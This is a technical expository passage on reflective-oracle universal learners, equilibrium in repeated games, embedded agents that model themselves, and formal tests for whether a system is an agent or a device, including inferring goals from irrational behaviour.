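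We write $\zeta=\bar\lambda_Q$ for the completed version. Completion can only raise probabilities, so multiplying both sides by $\zeta(x)$ gives $\zeta(xb)\ge 2^{-K(T)}\,\bar\lambda_T(xb)$ for every $T$. Thus $\zeta$ also has the dominance property, and it is now one of the hypotheses it dominates. A learner that predicts with $\zeta$ is a reflective universal learner.

The learner's list of hypotheses can now include the contrary opponent $D$, which an ordinary learner's list had to leave out. $D$ queries the oracle about whether $\zeta$ gives the next bit a probability above one half of being 1, and outputs the opposite. Whenever the learner's forecast is not exactly one half, $D$'s move is certain, and it carries at least one bit more surprise under the learner's forecast than under the hypothesis $D$. By dominance, the expected total of this extra surprise is at most the length of $D$.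 If $D$ is 200 bits long, the learner's forecast differs from exactly one half in at most 200 rounds on average, out of infinitely many. In all the other rounds, the learner gives even odds and the oracle picks $D$'s move at random.

### The best response is on the list too

A class of policies solves the grain-of-truth problem only if it contains the best responses to beliefs over the class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that this condition holds for any environment whose probabilities a program can estimate with the oracle's help. If later rewards are discounted, the program can estimate the value of each action to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead. However, it can never establish that two values are exactly equal, so it may never finish if it has to calculate both and take the larger. Instead, it makes a single oracle query, like the one in matching pennies. With more than two actions,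 the program compares them in pairs and keeps the better one each time.

Suppose a player knows the rules of a game and uses $\zeta$ as its belief about each opponent. The rules and these beliefs together form an environment of the required kind, so the player's best response is a program in the class. Every opponent who also uses $\zeta$ gives this program positive probability. The class also contains every computable policy.

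The earlier impossibility theorems don't rule this out. Nachbar's theorem assumes that every randomised policy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions that the original gives a reasonable probability. The new class contains a policy that, in round $t$, queries the oracle about the $t$-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic policy in the class is on that list, so in some round it takes an action that this policy never takes, and the assumption fails. Foster and Young's argument adds arbitrary real numbers to the payoffs, but most real numbers can't be computed by any program. The oracle can also adjust the odds it gives to the outputs of programs that never halt, so that two actions have exactly equal values.

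### Reaching equilibrium

Wyeth and colleagues apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to infinitely repeated games with known rules. They conclude that if all the players respond optimally to beliefs given by $\zeta$, their play almost surely settles close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds learn to choose heads or tails with nearly equal probability. This is surprising because a player who maximises expected reward never needs to randomise.

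Unknown games are harder, because a player who wrongly expects some action to cause a permanent loss may never try it. Leike and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the truth is among the player's hypotheses. Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The player draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the policy that would be best if it were true, for long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted reward, then draws again. The random draws lead the player to explore.

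In every computable game, if every player does this, the probability that each one is playing within any fixed margin of a best response tends to one. The players don't need to be told that other players exist, because each has only a list of possible environments, some of which contain agents. Their strategies can be limit-computable.

This theorem requires prior weights that add up to one and that a program can estimate. The universal prior's weights meet neither condition, so the theorem covers computable approximations to the universal prior but not the prior itself. Neither convergence theorem establishes how long the players will take to converge.

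### What an ideal agent costs

An ordinary universal learner can describe many agents briefly, but not one that reasons as well as the learner does. With a reflective oracle, a world program can include such an agent by making a single query. The query has to specify what the agent values and how it expects the world to respond, and the rest of the code is the same for every agent. None of these papers states a formula for the cost, but it follows from how they build agents:

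$$K(\text{agent}) \le K(\text{goal}) + K(\text{beliefs}) + c.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the universal machine and covers the comparison of actions and the call to the oracle. No term covers a body, a brain or how much the agent thinks.

The agent's beliefs may take very few bits to specify. If the agent starts from the reflective universal prior, its beliefs are the program $Q$, which all such agents share. If the agent knows exactly what world it is in, the query can refer to the world program's own code, as the players' queries did in matching pennies. Further agents need even fewer bits because they reuse the shared code. Suppose the shared code takes 300 bits and a typical goal takes 50. The first agent then takes 350 bits, and a second with a different goal adds little more than 50.

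The oracle gives physical hypotheses no comparable advantage. An ordinary program is an oracle program that never makes a query, so computable laws of nature have about the same length on both lists.

The formula counts only the bits needed to describe an agent. The hypothesis also needs a rule specifying where the agent's choices appear in the data, and a goal as intricate as a person's may take far more than 50 bits. A real agent's mistakes add to the total. A designer hypothesis must specify what the agent designed, so the short descriptions of agents do not by themselves show that the learner favours design.

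### Predictors that work part of the time

An agent hypothesis about a chess opponent does not predict the weather. If the learner observes both, the hypothesis can be useful only as part of a larger program. Predictors that make forecasts only some of the time are called sleeping experts, and Chiang and Wyeth study how well universal learners can use them.

Suppose the data fall into several stretches, and a different predictor $\nu_i$ is good at each. For a reflective universal learner, Chiang and Wyeth show that the total surprise on any string is at most

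$$K(\text{schedule})+\sum_i K(\nu_i)+\sum_i\big(\text{surprise of }\nu_i\text{ on stretch }i\big)+c,$$

where the schedule says when each stretch begins. The bound assumes nothing about how the data arose. Each predictor can also use the entire history before its stretch. If chess moves arrive on weekdays and weather readings at weekends, the chess predictor can resume on Monday with all the earlier games available to it, and the schedule takes only a few bits.

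This works because a hypothesis on the reflective list is a rule for the next bit given the past, so a program can switch from one rule to another at any point. A hypothesis on the ordinary list gives probabilities to whole strings, so its probability for the next bit is a ratio of two of these, which can be harder to approximate than either. For the ordinary universal prior, Chiang and Wyeth prove a bound only for stretches that are independent of one another. They cite earlier negative results suggesting that the stronger bound fails there when the switching never ends, but they have not proved this. In a note added in February 2026, they say that MIRI researchers apparently already knew of the connection between sleeping experts and reflective oracles.

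The bound means that the learner can benefit from treating something as an agent without having a complete theory of the world that contains it. The learner has to specify only the agent and the schedule, and other programs can predict the rest.

### One model of self and world, or two

Joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions and percepts as one sequence, can fail because no program produces its actions. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, rebuilds this agent on the reflective universal prior and calls it self-reflective AIXI. One of the new agent's hypotheses is a program that produces its actions, so the usual convergence results apply to its predictions.

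An alternative design, Self-AIXI, keeps two separate models, one for the agent's actions and one for the percepts that follow them. One might expect the joint model to have a deep advantage, since only it treats the agent as part of the world. Wyeth observes that with a reflective oracle the two designs are nearly equivalent. Let $J(h)$ be the probability that the joint model gives to a history $h$, and let $S(h)$ and $W(h)$ be the contributions of the separate models of self and world. Then there are positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for every history,

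$$c_1\,S(h)\,W(h)\;\le\; J(h)\;\le\; c_2\,S(h)\,W(h).$$

The first inequality holds because the two separate models, one used for actions and the other for percepts, combine into a single program on the joint model's list, so the joint model gives it positive weight. The second holds because the joint model's forecasts of percepts alone come from a program on the world model's list, and its forecasts of actions come from one on the self model's list. The total surprise of the two designs, measured in bits, therefore never differs by more than a fixed amount. An agent that starts out treating itself as separate from the world can approximately learn that it is part of the world, and an agent that starts with the joint model can learn that it is separate.

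Self-reflective AIXI plans only its current action, picking the one with the highest expected reward, and predicts its later actions. Wyeth illustrates the advantage with a robot cleaning a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there.

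The disadvantage is that the agent may not trust itself. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims very well wants to reach a nearby island, but could also choose to sink after jumping into the water. If it isn't sure that it would choose to swim, it may stay on shore and never find out whether it would have.

To limit this problem, Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent is close to optimal if it is sufficiently confident that it will keep following its own decision rule. According to a later note in the same post, the theorem is broken as stated. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it would not take. Wyeth suggests that an oracle chosen to favour cooperation might repair the argument, but doubts that the original statement is true.

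*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample. For any fixed number of planning steps, there are a universal machine and a computable world in which the agent never converges to the best policy by the standard of its own beliefs, even though the truth is among its hypotheses.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues also propose a different oracle, which takes queries about only one mixture $\rho$, whereas a reflective oracle takes queries about any program. Each query tests whether $\rho$ gives the next bit $b$ a probability above $p$ after the history $h$. The mixture, which they call the reflective universal inductor, averages over programs that can consult this same oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists for every suitable universal prior, but don't know whether it is unique.

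The new oracle's main advantage is that it leaves the missing probability of programs that never finish out of the mixture, as Solomonoff's original theory does. A reflective oracle assigns that probability arbitrarily to 0 or 1, which affects the learner's forecasts for reasons unrelated to simplicity.

In exchange, all agents that use the oracle must share the same prior, whereas one reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. For each bit of output, a program must also fix a limit on its number of queries before making any. This rules out exact planning over an infinite future, so Meulemans and colleagues use agents that plan approximately, looking further ahead and calculating more accurately as time passes. When several such agents share a world, that world is among each agent's hypotheses.

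They describe these agents as having "infinite-order theory of mind". In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, and its order is the number of nested levels, as in "I think that you think". The interactive POMDPs of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a chosen level. These agents don't work through the levels one by one. The fixed point that defines the oracle makes all their predictions of one another consistent, and because the true world is on each agent's list of hypotheses, those predictions converge to the truth. This doesn't require the agents to attribute goals to anyone, since a program that describes another player only as a policy, without goals, would also satisfy the theorem.

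### Agents that share code

Suppose one agent's program is 10,000 bits long, and another agent's differs from it by only 100 bits. Described separately, the two take about 20,000 bits. A world program that contains both can state the common part once, so it needs only about 10,100 bits plus the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues define the functional similarity of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ by how much the prior weight of the two together exceeds the product of their separate weights. Roughly, and up to a constant, it is

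$$K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\pi\text{ and }\nu\text{ together}),$$

which is about 9,900 bits in this example. They prove that for every universal machine and every oracle, some pairs have a similarity greater than any given number. A universal learner that models itself as part of the world therefore cannot treat its own policy and its surroundings as independent.

The result on similarity is compatible with Wyeth's finding that separate models do almost as well as a joint one, because Wyeth's finding concerns the probabilities of histories, while the result on similarity concerns the prior weights of particular hypotheses. The separate world model includes a program that makes the joint model's forecasts of percepts, including any inference from the agent's actions to its surroundings. Using that program adds a fixed penalty in bits, which becomes negligible over a long history but could easily change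 a decision in the first round.

The theorem also supports weaker conclusions about other minds than the example suggests, because it applies whenever a policy and an environment share code, even if the environment contains no agent. Meulemans and colleagues use a contrived family of programs for the proof, then extend the result to a wide range of policies and environments built from the same subroutines, provided that an observer could recover the subroutines from behaviour. So the prior favours worlds that resemble the learner's own program, including worlds with other agents like the learner.

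Similarity also affects what agents do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, and classical game theory still recommends defecting. An agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else can treat its choice as evidence about the copy's choice. It then expects the copy to match its cooperation, which gives both a higher payoff than mutual defection. Ortega's imitating agent is designed to ignore this kind of evidence.

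Cooperation is not guaranteed, however. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs and play does not contradict those beliefs. Two copies can satisfy this definition by defecting forever if each expects the other to defect regardless of its own action, because neither sees what would have happened if it had cooperated.

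## Deciding from behaviour whether a system is an agent or a device

To measure how much weight a learner gives to agents, we first have to decide which of its hypotheses describe agents. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test that needs only a record of a system's inputs and outputs. The test compares a device description, which states directly which output follows which inputs, with an agent description, which states what the system is trying to achieve and derives the outputs from that. A device in this sense is more like the bare policy in matching pennies than like a physical hypothesis, because it contains no laws of nature and no body.

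"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" compares descriptions by goal and by mechanism using three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A game-playing computer is easier to describe by its goal, even if it only reacts to each position without searching ahead. One of the neural networks in the go program AlphaGo plays this way, and its goal is much easier to state than its long list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A thermostat falls between the stone and the computer, since "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short.

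### Two averages and Bayes' rule

Suppose an observer has recorded a system's inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ over $T$ steps. The observer starts with a list of devices $d$ and a list of goals $u$, and gives each entry a prior weight. Each list then gives the recorded outputs an average probability:

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x),\qquad M_g(y\mid x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y\mid x).$$

Here $d(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the outputs if the system is device $d$, and $\pi_u(y\mid x)$ is their probability if it is an agent with goal $u$. Orseau and colleagues start the two classes at even odds, so by Bayes' rule

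$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

Calculating $\pi_u$ takes more work, because a goal doesn't imply any behaviour until we add beliefs and a way of choosing. The observer supplies a model of the environment and works out which actions have the highest expected reward at each step. The agent takes one of these best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and one of the others with probability $\varepsilon$. Since the observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, the test averages over all values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1:

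$$\pi_u(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}\prod_{k\,\text{best}}\frac{1}{b_k}\prod_{k\,\text{not best}}\frac{1}{A-b_k}.$$

$A$ is the number of possible actions, $b_k$ is the number tied for best at step $k$, and $T^+$ is the number of steps on which the system took a best action. The first product runs over those steps and the second over the rest, so an agent that sometimes fails to take a best action can still be classified as an agent.

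### Six trajectories in a grid world

Orseau and colleagues try the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze with a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. An experimenter supplies the moves, so the triangle has no goal of its own against which to check the test's result.

The list of goals has four entries, one for reaching each balloon, with equal weights. A device reacts only to its last move and to the square in front of it, which may be a wall, empty floor or one of the balloons. That makes 24 possible situations and more than $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. To allow for noisy devices as well, the test averages over all possible odds of each move in each situation $c$:

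$$M_d(y\mid x)=\prod_c\frac{3!\;n_{c1}!\,n_{c2}!\,n_{c3}!\,n_{c4}!}{(n_c+3)!},$$

where $n_{ci}$ is how often the triangle made move $i$ in situation $c$, and $n_c$ is the total for that situation.

The algorithm first solves the maze once for each balloon to find the best moves from every square. It then goes through the trajectory and counts the best moves for each goal and the moves made in each situation. It puts these counts into the two formulas. The results below are converted from natural logarithms to bits.

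| Trajectory | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour, in 66 steps | 120.5 | 103.9 | 99.999% |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | almost 0 |
| Heads for magenta, then turns back to green | 93.0 | 43.7 | almost 1 |
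| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

The triangle took 30 more steps to reach the blue balloon than the shortest route, which takes 36. The test still strongly favours an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reaction rule would be unlikely to get there. The triangle that turns at walls is almost certainly a device. The likelihoods in the paper imply a gap of about 37 bits between the two hypotheses, whereas the posterior printed beside them implies about 25, but either gap is large enough to support this conclusion.

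The random walk shows a limit of the test. A hypothesis that gives each move a probability of one quarter has exactly 200 bits of surprise after 100 moves, less than either average. The test assumes that one of its two classes explains the trajectory, so the 92% for a device means only that the device average predicted the walk slightly better than the agent average.

### A six-step walk

We can follow the calculation by hand on a shorter trajectory. Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes six more steps that way across empty floor. The magenta balloon is ten squares ahead of it, and the other three balloons are behind it in the same row.

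For a device, all six steps happen in the same situation. The device average initially favours no move, so it gives the first step a probability of 1/4. After one step to the right, it gives the next a probability of 2/5, and the remaining four get 3/6, 4/7, 5/8 and 6/9. The product of the six probabilities is 1/84, or 6.4 bits of surprise.

For an agent that wants the magenta balloon, moving right is the only best action each time. Averaging over $\varepsilon$ gives the six steps probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/7, whose product is 1/7. An agent that wanted one of the other balloons would have made six mistakes in a row, which has a probability of only 1/5,103. With a weight of one quarter on each goal,

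$$M_g=\tfrac14\left(\tfrac17+\tfrac{3}{5103}\right)\approx\tfrac{1}{28},$$

or 4.8 bits. The odds are about three to one in favour of an agent, a probability of 75%. If the balloon were further away and the triangle kept going, the probability would pass 95% after about twenty steps.

However, a puck sliding across ice would leave the same record. The device list gives no special weight to inertia, so a learner using it has to learn from scratch that things moving right tend to keep moving right. If we give a tenth of the device weight to the rule "repeat the last move", the probability of an agent after six steps falls from 75% to 24%. It also falls to 24% if we instead lengthen the list of goals to forty equally weighted balloons, all but the magenta one behind the triangle. If we take the magenta balloon off the original list, the probability falls below 2%.

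### How the lists decide the verdict

The result for the trajectory that turned back from magenta to green depends even more on which agents are on the list. If every agent keeps one goal throughout, the surprise is 132.9 bits, and the test favours a device by 40 bits. If the agents may change their minds, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, the test favours an agent by 49 bits, which is the result in the table. For an agent that never changes its mind, allowing for such changes adds at most $\log_2(t+1)$ bits to the surprise, which is less than seven after 100 steps.

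MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, find a similar dependence with a different measure. They score a policy by how much better a goal predicts its decisions than random choice does, allowing for any level of competence. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores one bit per left-or-right decision, and a mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. In one experiment, they widened the target area in a grid world from one square to four and scored the optimal policy each time. The score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more policies would do well by luck. The score stayed high when they allowed any goal defined over the squares, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest target squares and so looked like a policy whose goal was only those squares.

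A test can also sample goals at random instead of listing them. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) estimates how much more likely a policy is to come from nearly optimal pursuit of a random reward than from a random draw of policies. In worlds with ten states, the most useful feature for a classifier trained to distinguish the two sources was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that kept moving and could reach more states got higher scores. A night watchman whose goal is to stay at the door would therefore tend to score lower than someone who keeps moving.

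For an observer with unlimited computing power, Orseau and colleagues suggest using the universal prior for both lists. But the list of devices then includes every program that consists of a planner and a goal. They point out that describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, roughly the length of the planner. The evidence for an agent can never exceed that number, however long the record is. On a universal machine with a built-in planning instruction, the number would be close to zero, so the test could hardly ever favour an agent.

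They also consider the speed prior, which penalises programs for running time as well as length. This prior penalises a device for the time it spends planning but does not penalise an agent for planning, so nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the length of each goal, which would give a 50-bit goal a weight of $2^{-100}$. They offer the doubling only as an example, and a different factor would move the boundary between agents and devices.

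### Reading a thermostat as an agent

A second group of researchers studies "as-if" agency, or what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent without deciding whether it really is one. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume we already know how the system works inside. They ask whether we can consistently read its internal states as beliefs and its outputs as rational choices, rather than comparing predictions.

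Their systems have internal states, receive inputs, and produce outputs that depend only on the current state. To read such a system as an agent, we choose a POMDP, which supplies a hidden world and rewards, and a map from each internal state to a belief about that world. The reading is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- After any input that the reading treats as possible, the system moves to a state whose assigned belief is the one Bayes' rule requires.
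- In every state, the output is the best action given the assigned belief.

A simple thermostat has two states, "on" and "off". A "cold" signal switches it on and a "warm" signal switches it off. We can read "on" as certainty that the room is cold and "off" as certainty that it is warm, and assume that the thermostat trusts its sensor completely. We set the reward to 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone, and 0 otherwise. Both conditions then hold, so the thermostat counts as an agent that wants a comfortable room.

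In a second, equally consistent reading, the thermostat believes that the "cold" signal means the room is too hot and that its switch turns on a cooler. These beliefs are wrong, but it reasons correctly from them, and Biehl and Virgo require only consistency. The hidden world and the rewards are part of the reading and don't need to exist outside it.

Some ways of attributing beliefs to a thermostat do fail. Suppose we say it believes that its sensor is right 90% of the time, and that the room stays as it is from one step to the next 80% of the time, whatever the thermostat does. A "cold" signal should then raise its confidence that the room is cold from 90% to 96%, or from 10% to 76%. But the thermostat ends up in the same "on" state in both cases, and one state can't stand for two different beliefs.

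Biehl and Virgo require exact Bayesian updating, which they acknowledge excludes systems that reason only approximately. The test in *Agents and Devices* is less strict, since it allows agents to make mistakes at any frequency.

### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They assume the observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do after inputs that never occurred. They then look for every combination of world and goal for which this policy is optimal.

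McGregor and colleagues call such a combination a teleo-environment. It takes the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and on each step may also produce a success signal that the system cannot see. The goal is always to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once. If a system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, they consider it permissible to attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system.

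Every policy is permissibly an agent in this sense, because all policies are equally good in a world where success never occurs. A stricter condition requires the policy to be the only optimal one, so that the beliefs and goal determine exactly what the system does. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a policy meets this condition if and only if it is deterministic.

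One half of the proof constructs a world to fit the policy. For our thermostat, this world sends "cold" and "warm" signals at random and produces success with probability 3/4 on each step, as long as the system follows the thermostat's rule. Once the system breaks the rule, success is impossible. The thermostat eventually succeeds with probability 1. A system that breaks the rule on its first move succeeds with probability 3/4, and one that first breaks it on its third move succeeds with probability 63/64. Since the signals are random, any policy that differs from the thermostat's has some chance of breaking the rule before it succeeds.

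The other half rules out randomised policies. If a system tosses a coin to choose between two rules, its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of the rules does at least as well on its own.

The attributed beliefs also change consistently over time, but they are not quite what a neutral observer would believe. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step but can't tell whether it did. Action A brings further success if the first step succeeded, but only action B brings success if it failed. The system should choose B, because if it has already succeeded, nothing more matters. An optimal system therefore acts as if it were certain that it had failed so far, so the beliefs we attribute to it depend on its goal. McGregor and colleagues also show that we can choose another permissible reading, with the same chances of success, whose beliefs do follow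 the ordinary version of Bayes' rule.

### Where the two approaches conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from asking different questions. Orseau and colleagues ask which kind of description better predicts one record of behaviour, given a list of goals and a model of the environment. Biehl and Virgo ask whether a particular reading of a system as an agent is consistent with its machinery, and McGregor and colleagues ask which such readings are consistent with its whole policy. A thermostat can have many consistent readings as an agent and still be easier to predict as a device. Both sides also accept that the observer matters. The subtitle of *Agents and Devices* calls its definition of agency "relative", and its probabilities depend explicitly on the observer's background knowledge. In the as-if programme, the observer chooses whether to treat a system as an agent and which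 agent to treat it as.

They do disagree about whether behaviour can show that a system belongs to a special class. Simon McGregor, who also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*, and his colleagues now doubt that behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. They proved that every deterministic device is uniquely optimal for some goal, so that property cannot be what distinguishes agents.

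The triangle that ran in circles shows how serious this is for the test, which favoured a device by 28 bits. If we add a fifth goal that rewards each next step around the circle, and weight all five goals equally, then all 25 of the triangle's moves are the best ones for that goal. Their surprise under the agent hypothesis falls to about 7 bits, and the test now favours an agent by 19 bits for the same moves.

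MacDermott and colleagues think that any measure of goal-directedness must guard against goals made to fit the system's behaviour. One way is to exclude goals about the system's own actions, which their measure can do by defining goals over states of the world. Another is to penalise complicated goals, for example by the length of their descriptions. A goal that rewards a device's exact behaviour has to contain the device's rule, so its description cannot be much shorter than the device's. McGregor and colleagues' theorem does not take description length into account, so it does not refute a test that penalises long goals.

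The penalty does not make the test work for a universal learner, though. None of these papers derives the following bound, but it follows from their constructions. For any deterministic device, we can use a short fixed wrapper to write a goal that rewards exactly what the device does. The surprise under the agent description, in bits, then exceeds the device's length by at most the wrapper's length plus $\log_2(T+1)$. Similarly, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a planner. Apart from the slowly growing logarithm, the test's result for any deterministic system therefore depends on the lengths of a wrapper and a planner. Both lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, so the universal prior does not by itself sort its hypotheses into agents and devices.

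Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so that wandering at random reaches it as well as any other behaviour. These cases show that a score is meaningless until we specify the possible goals and what the system can affect. But once two observers agree on these and on the environment, they will calculate the same probability, and both will classify the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon as an agent.

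McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank the permissible readings. They suspect that the ranking depends on the limits of real systems, and give an example of how such limits change what a goal can explain. A driver on a motorway with identical exits wants to leave at the second one, but has no memory and so cannot tell whether an exit has already gone by. Always turning off fails, and so does always driving on. The best memoryless policy is to toss a fair coin at every exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. This random policy is the only optimal one for drivers without memory, but no goal could make it the only optimal one among all possible policies. A universal learner can take such limits into account only if it uses extra bits to describe them.

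## Inferring a goal from behaviour that may not be rational

A driver who passes an exit may have forgotten to turn off, or may want to go further. To tell which, an observer has to work out both what the driver wants and how well the driver acts on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour, usually assumes that people choose the best action apart from random slips. But many human mistakes are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They argue that neither unlimited observation nor a preference for simple explanations is enough to identify a person's goals.

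### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's behaviour into two parts. A reward $R$ gives a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward fit a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so the observer would learn nothing new by watching for longer.

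Every reward then fits every policy, because the planner may ignore the reward and output that policy. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the helper does, the loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

Suppose Ben eats biscuits whenever they are on the table but never when they are in the cupboard. At least five pairs of a goal and a decision procedure fit this behaviour exactly.

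| Reading | Reward | Planner | How to help Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 for leaving biscuits alone, 0 for eating them | Takes the best action, but eats anything in plain sight | Hide the biscuits |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for doing what Ben does, 0 for anything else | Takes the best action | Change nothing |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for doing what Ben does, 0 for anything else | Takes the worst action | Make him do the opposite |
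| No reward | 0 for everything | Follows Ben's rule whatever the reward | Nothing makes a difference |
| Reversed | −1 for leaving biscuits alone, 0 for eating them | Flips the sign of the reward, then acts as in the ordinary reading | Put the biscuits on the table |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the maximiser, the minimiser and the planner without a reward degenerate, because they fit any policy and reveal nothing about what the person wants.

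### The argument from length

All five readings predict each of Ben's actions with certainty, so their surprise is zero and only their lengths can distinguish them. Like the made-to-fit goals for devices, a reward made to fit a person's every action is only slightly longer than the policy, because it consists of the policy and a short wrapper.

Take the shortest pair that fits a policy. Running its planner on its reward produces the policy, which takes only a few extra instructions. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The planner without a reward is just the policy with an input that it never reads. The perfect maximiser's reward is the policy in its wrapper, and the minimiser only adds two changes of sign. Therefore

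$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\text{shortest pair})+c,$$

where $c$ is the length of these extra instructions.

Penalising slow programs does not remove the problem, because the planner without a reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the length of the reward alone still allows the planner without a reward, and limiting the length of the planner alone still allows the other two degenerate pairs, whose planners are very simple. If we require planner and reward to be about equally long, a pair can still meet the requirement by using one degenerate reading in half of all situations and another in the rest.

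### What the constant hides

The inequality follows almost directly from a definition. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if $c$ is small in it, meaning "intuitively low enough". The substantial claim is that ordinary languages meet this standard, which is plausible because finding the best of several actions takes one short loop. But they acknowledge that in a contrived language the ordinary reading could be written as a single symbol, while every other pair could be extremely long.

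Even a small constant matters to a universal learner. If $c$ is 40 bits, then under the inequality the ordinary reading could be 40 bits shorter than each degenerate pair, and so about a trillion times more probable. The inequality limits how much longer than the ordinary reading the degenerate pairs can be, but doesn't establish that they are shorter.

The shortest program for a chess computer's moves is likely to consist of a search procedure and the goal of checkmate. A planner without a reward would need the same search and goal inside it, plus an instruction to ignore the official reward. That program would probably be longer, so simplicity would favour the ordinary reading, in which the computer pursues checkmate, if only by the length of that instruction.

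### Is the ordinary reading of a person longer?

Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity misleads us about people also depends on the ordinary reading of a person being much longer than the shortest pair. They conjecture that it is, and give three informal arguments.

Human bias is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner has to get the size of every such effect right. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so any particular interpretation contains many arbitrary choices. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes, and they have not found one.

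The complexity of bias proves less than it seems to, because the policy contains that complexity too. If Ben pays more for chocolate after seeing a high number, every program for his policy must include that fact, whether or not it counts as a mistake. The ordinary reading can be longer than the shortest pair only if it contains information that the policy does not.

Critics add that the same reasoning would undermine physics. The history of the universe also fits a degenerate theory with an empty initial state and a single law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity cannot lead physicists to the true laws. The comparison weakens the argument from past failure, since physicists haven't found a complete theory either. But Ben's helper needs the correct split, whereas someone who only wants to predict events can use any theory that predicts them correctly.

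The point about extra information can be made precise. Let $b$ be a table of how much each of a person's actions falls short of the best one available, according to a given reading. A planner and reward determine both $\pi$ and $b$, so apart from a constant,

$$K(p,R)\ge K(\pi\text{ and }b\text{ together}).$$

For the degenerate pairs, $b$ is trivial because the maximiser and the planner without a reward never fall short, and the minimiser always does as badly as possible. For the ordinary reading of a person, $b$ is a huge table. If it contains a hundred independent yes-or-no judgements that no short program can recover from the policy, the ordinary reading is about a hundred bits longer, so the odds against it are about $10^{30}$ to one.

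However, if the shortest program for the policy already has one part for wanting and another for planning, $b$ may add almost nothing to its length. Nobody knows the shortest program for a human being. It may not divide into these two parts, since a brain has many components and it is unclear which should count as the reward. The conjecture is plausible but unproven.

### Wanting the opposite

The reversed reading does not depend on that conjecture. If a planner and a reward together fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, and the new pair will fit too while being only a few instructions longer. So even if simplicity favoured the ordinary reading of a person, a reading in which they want exactly the opposite would be almost as simple.

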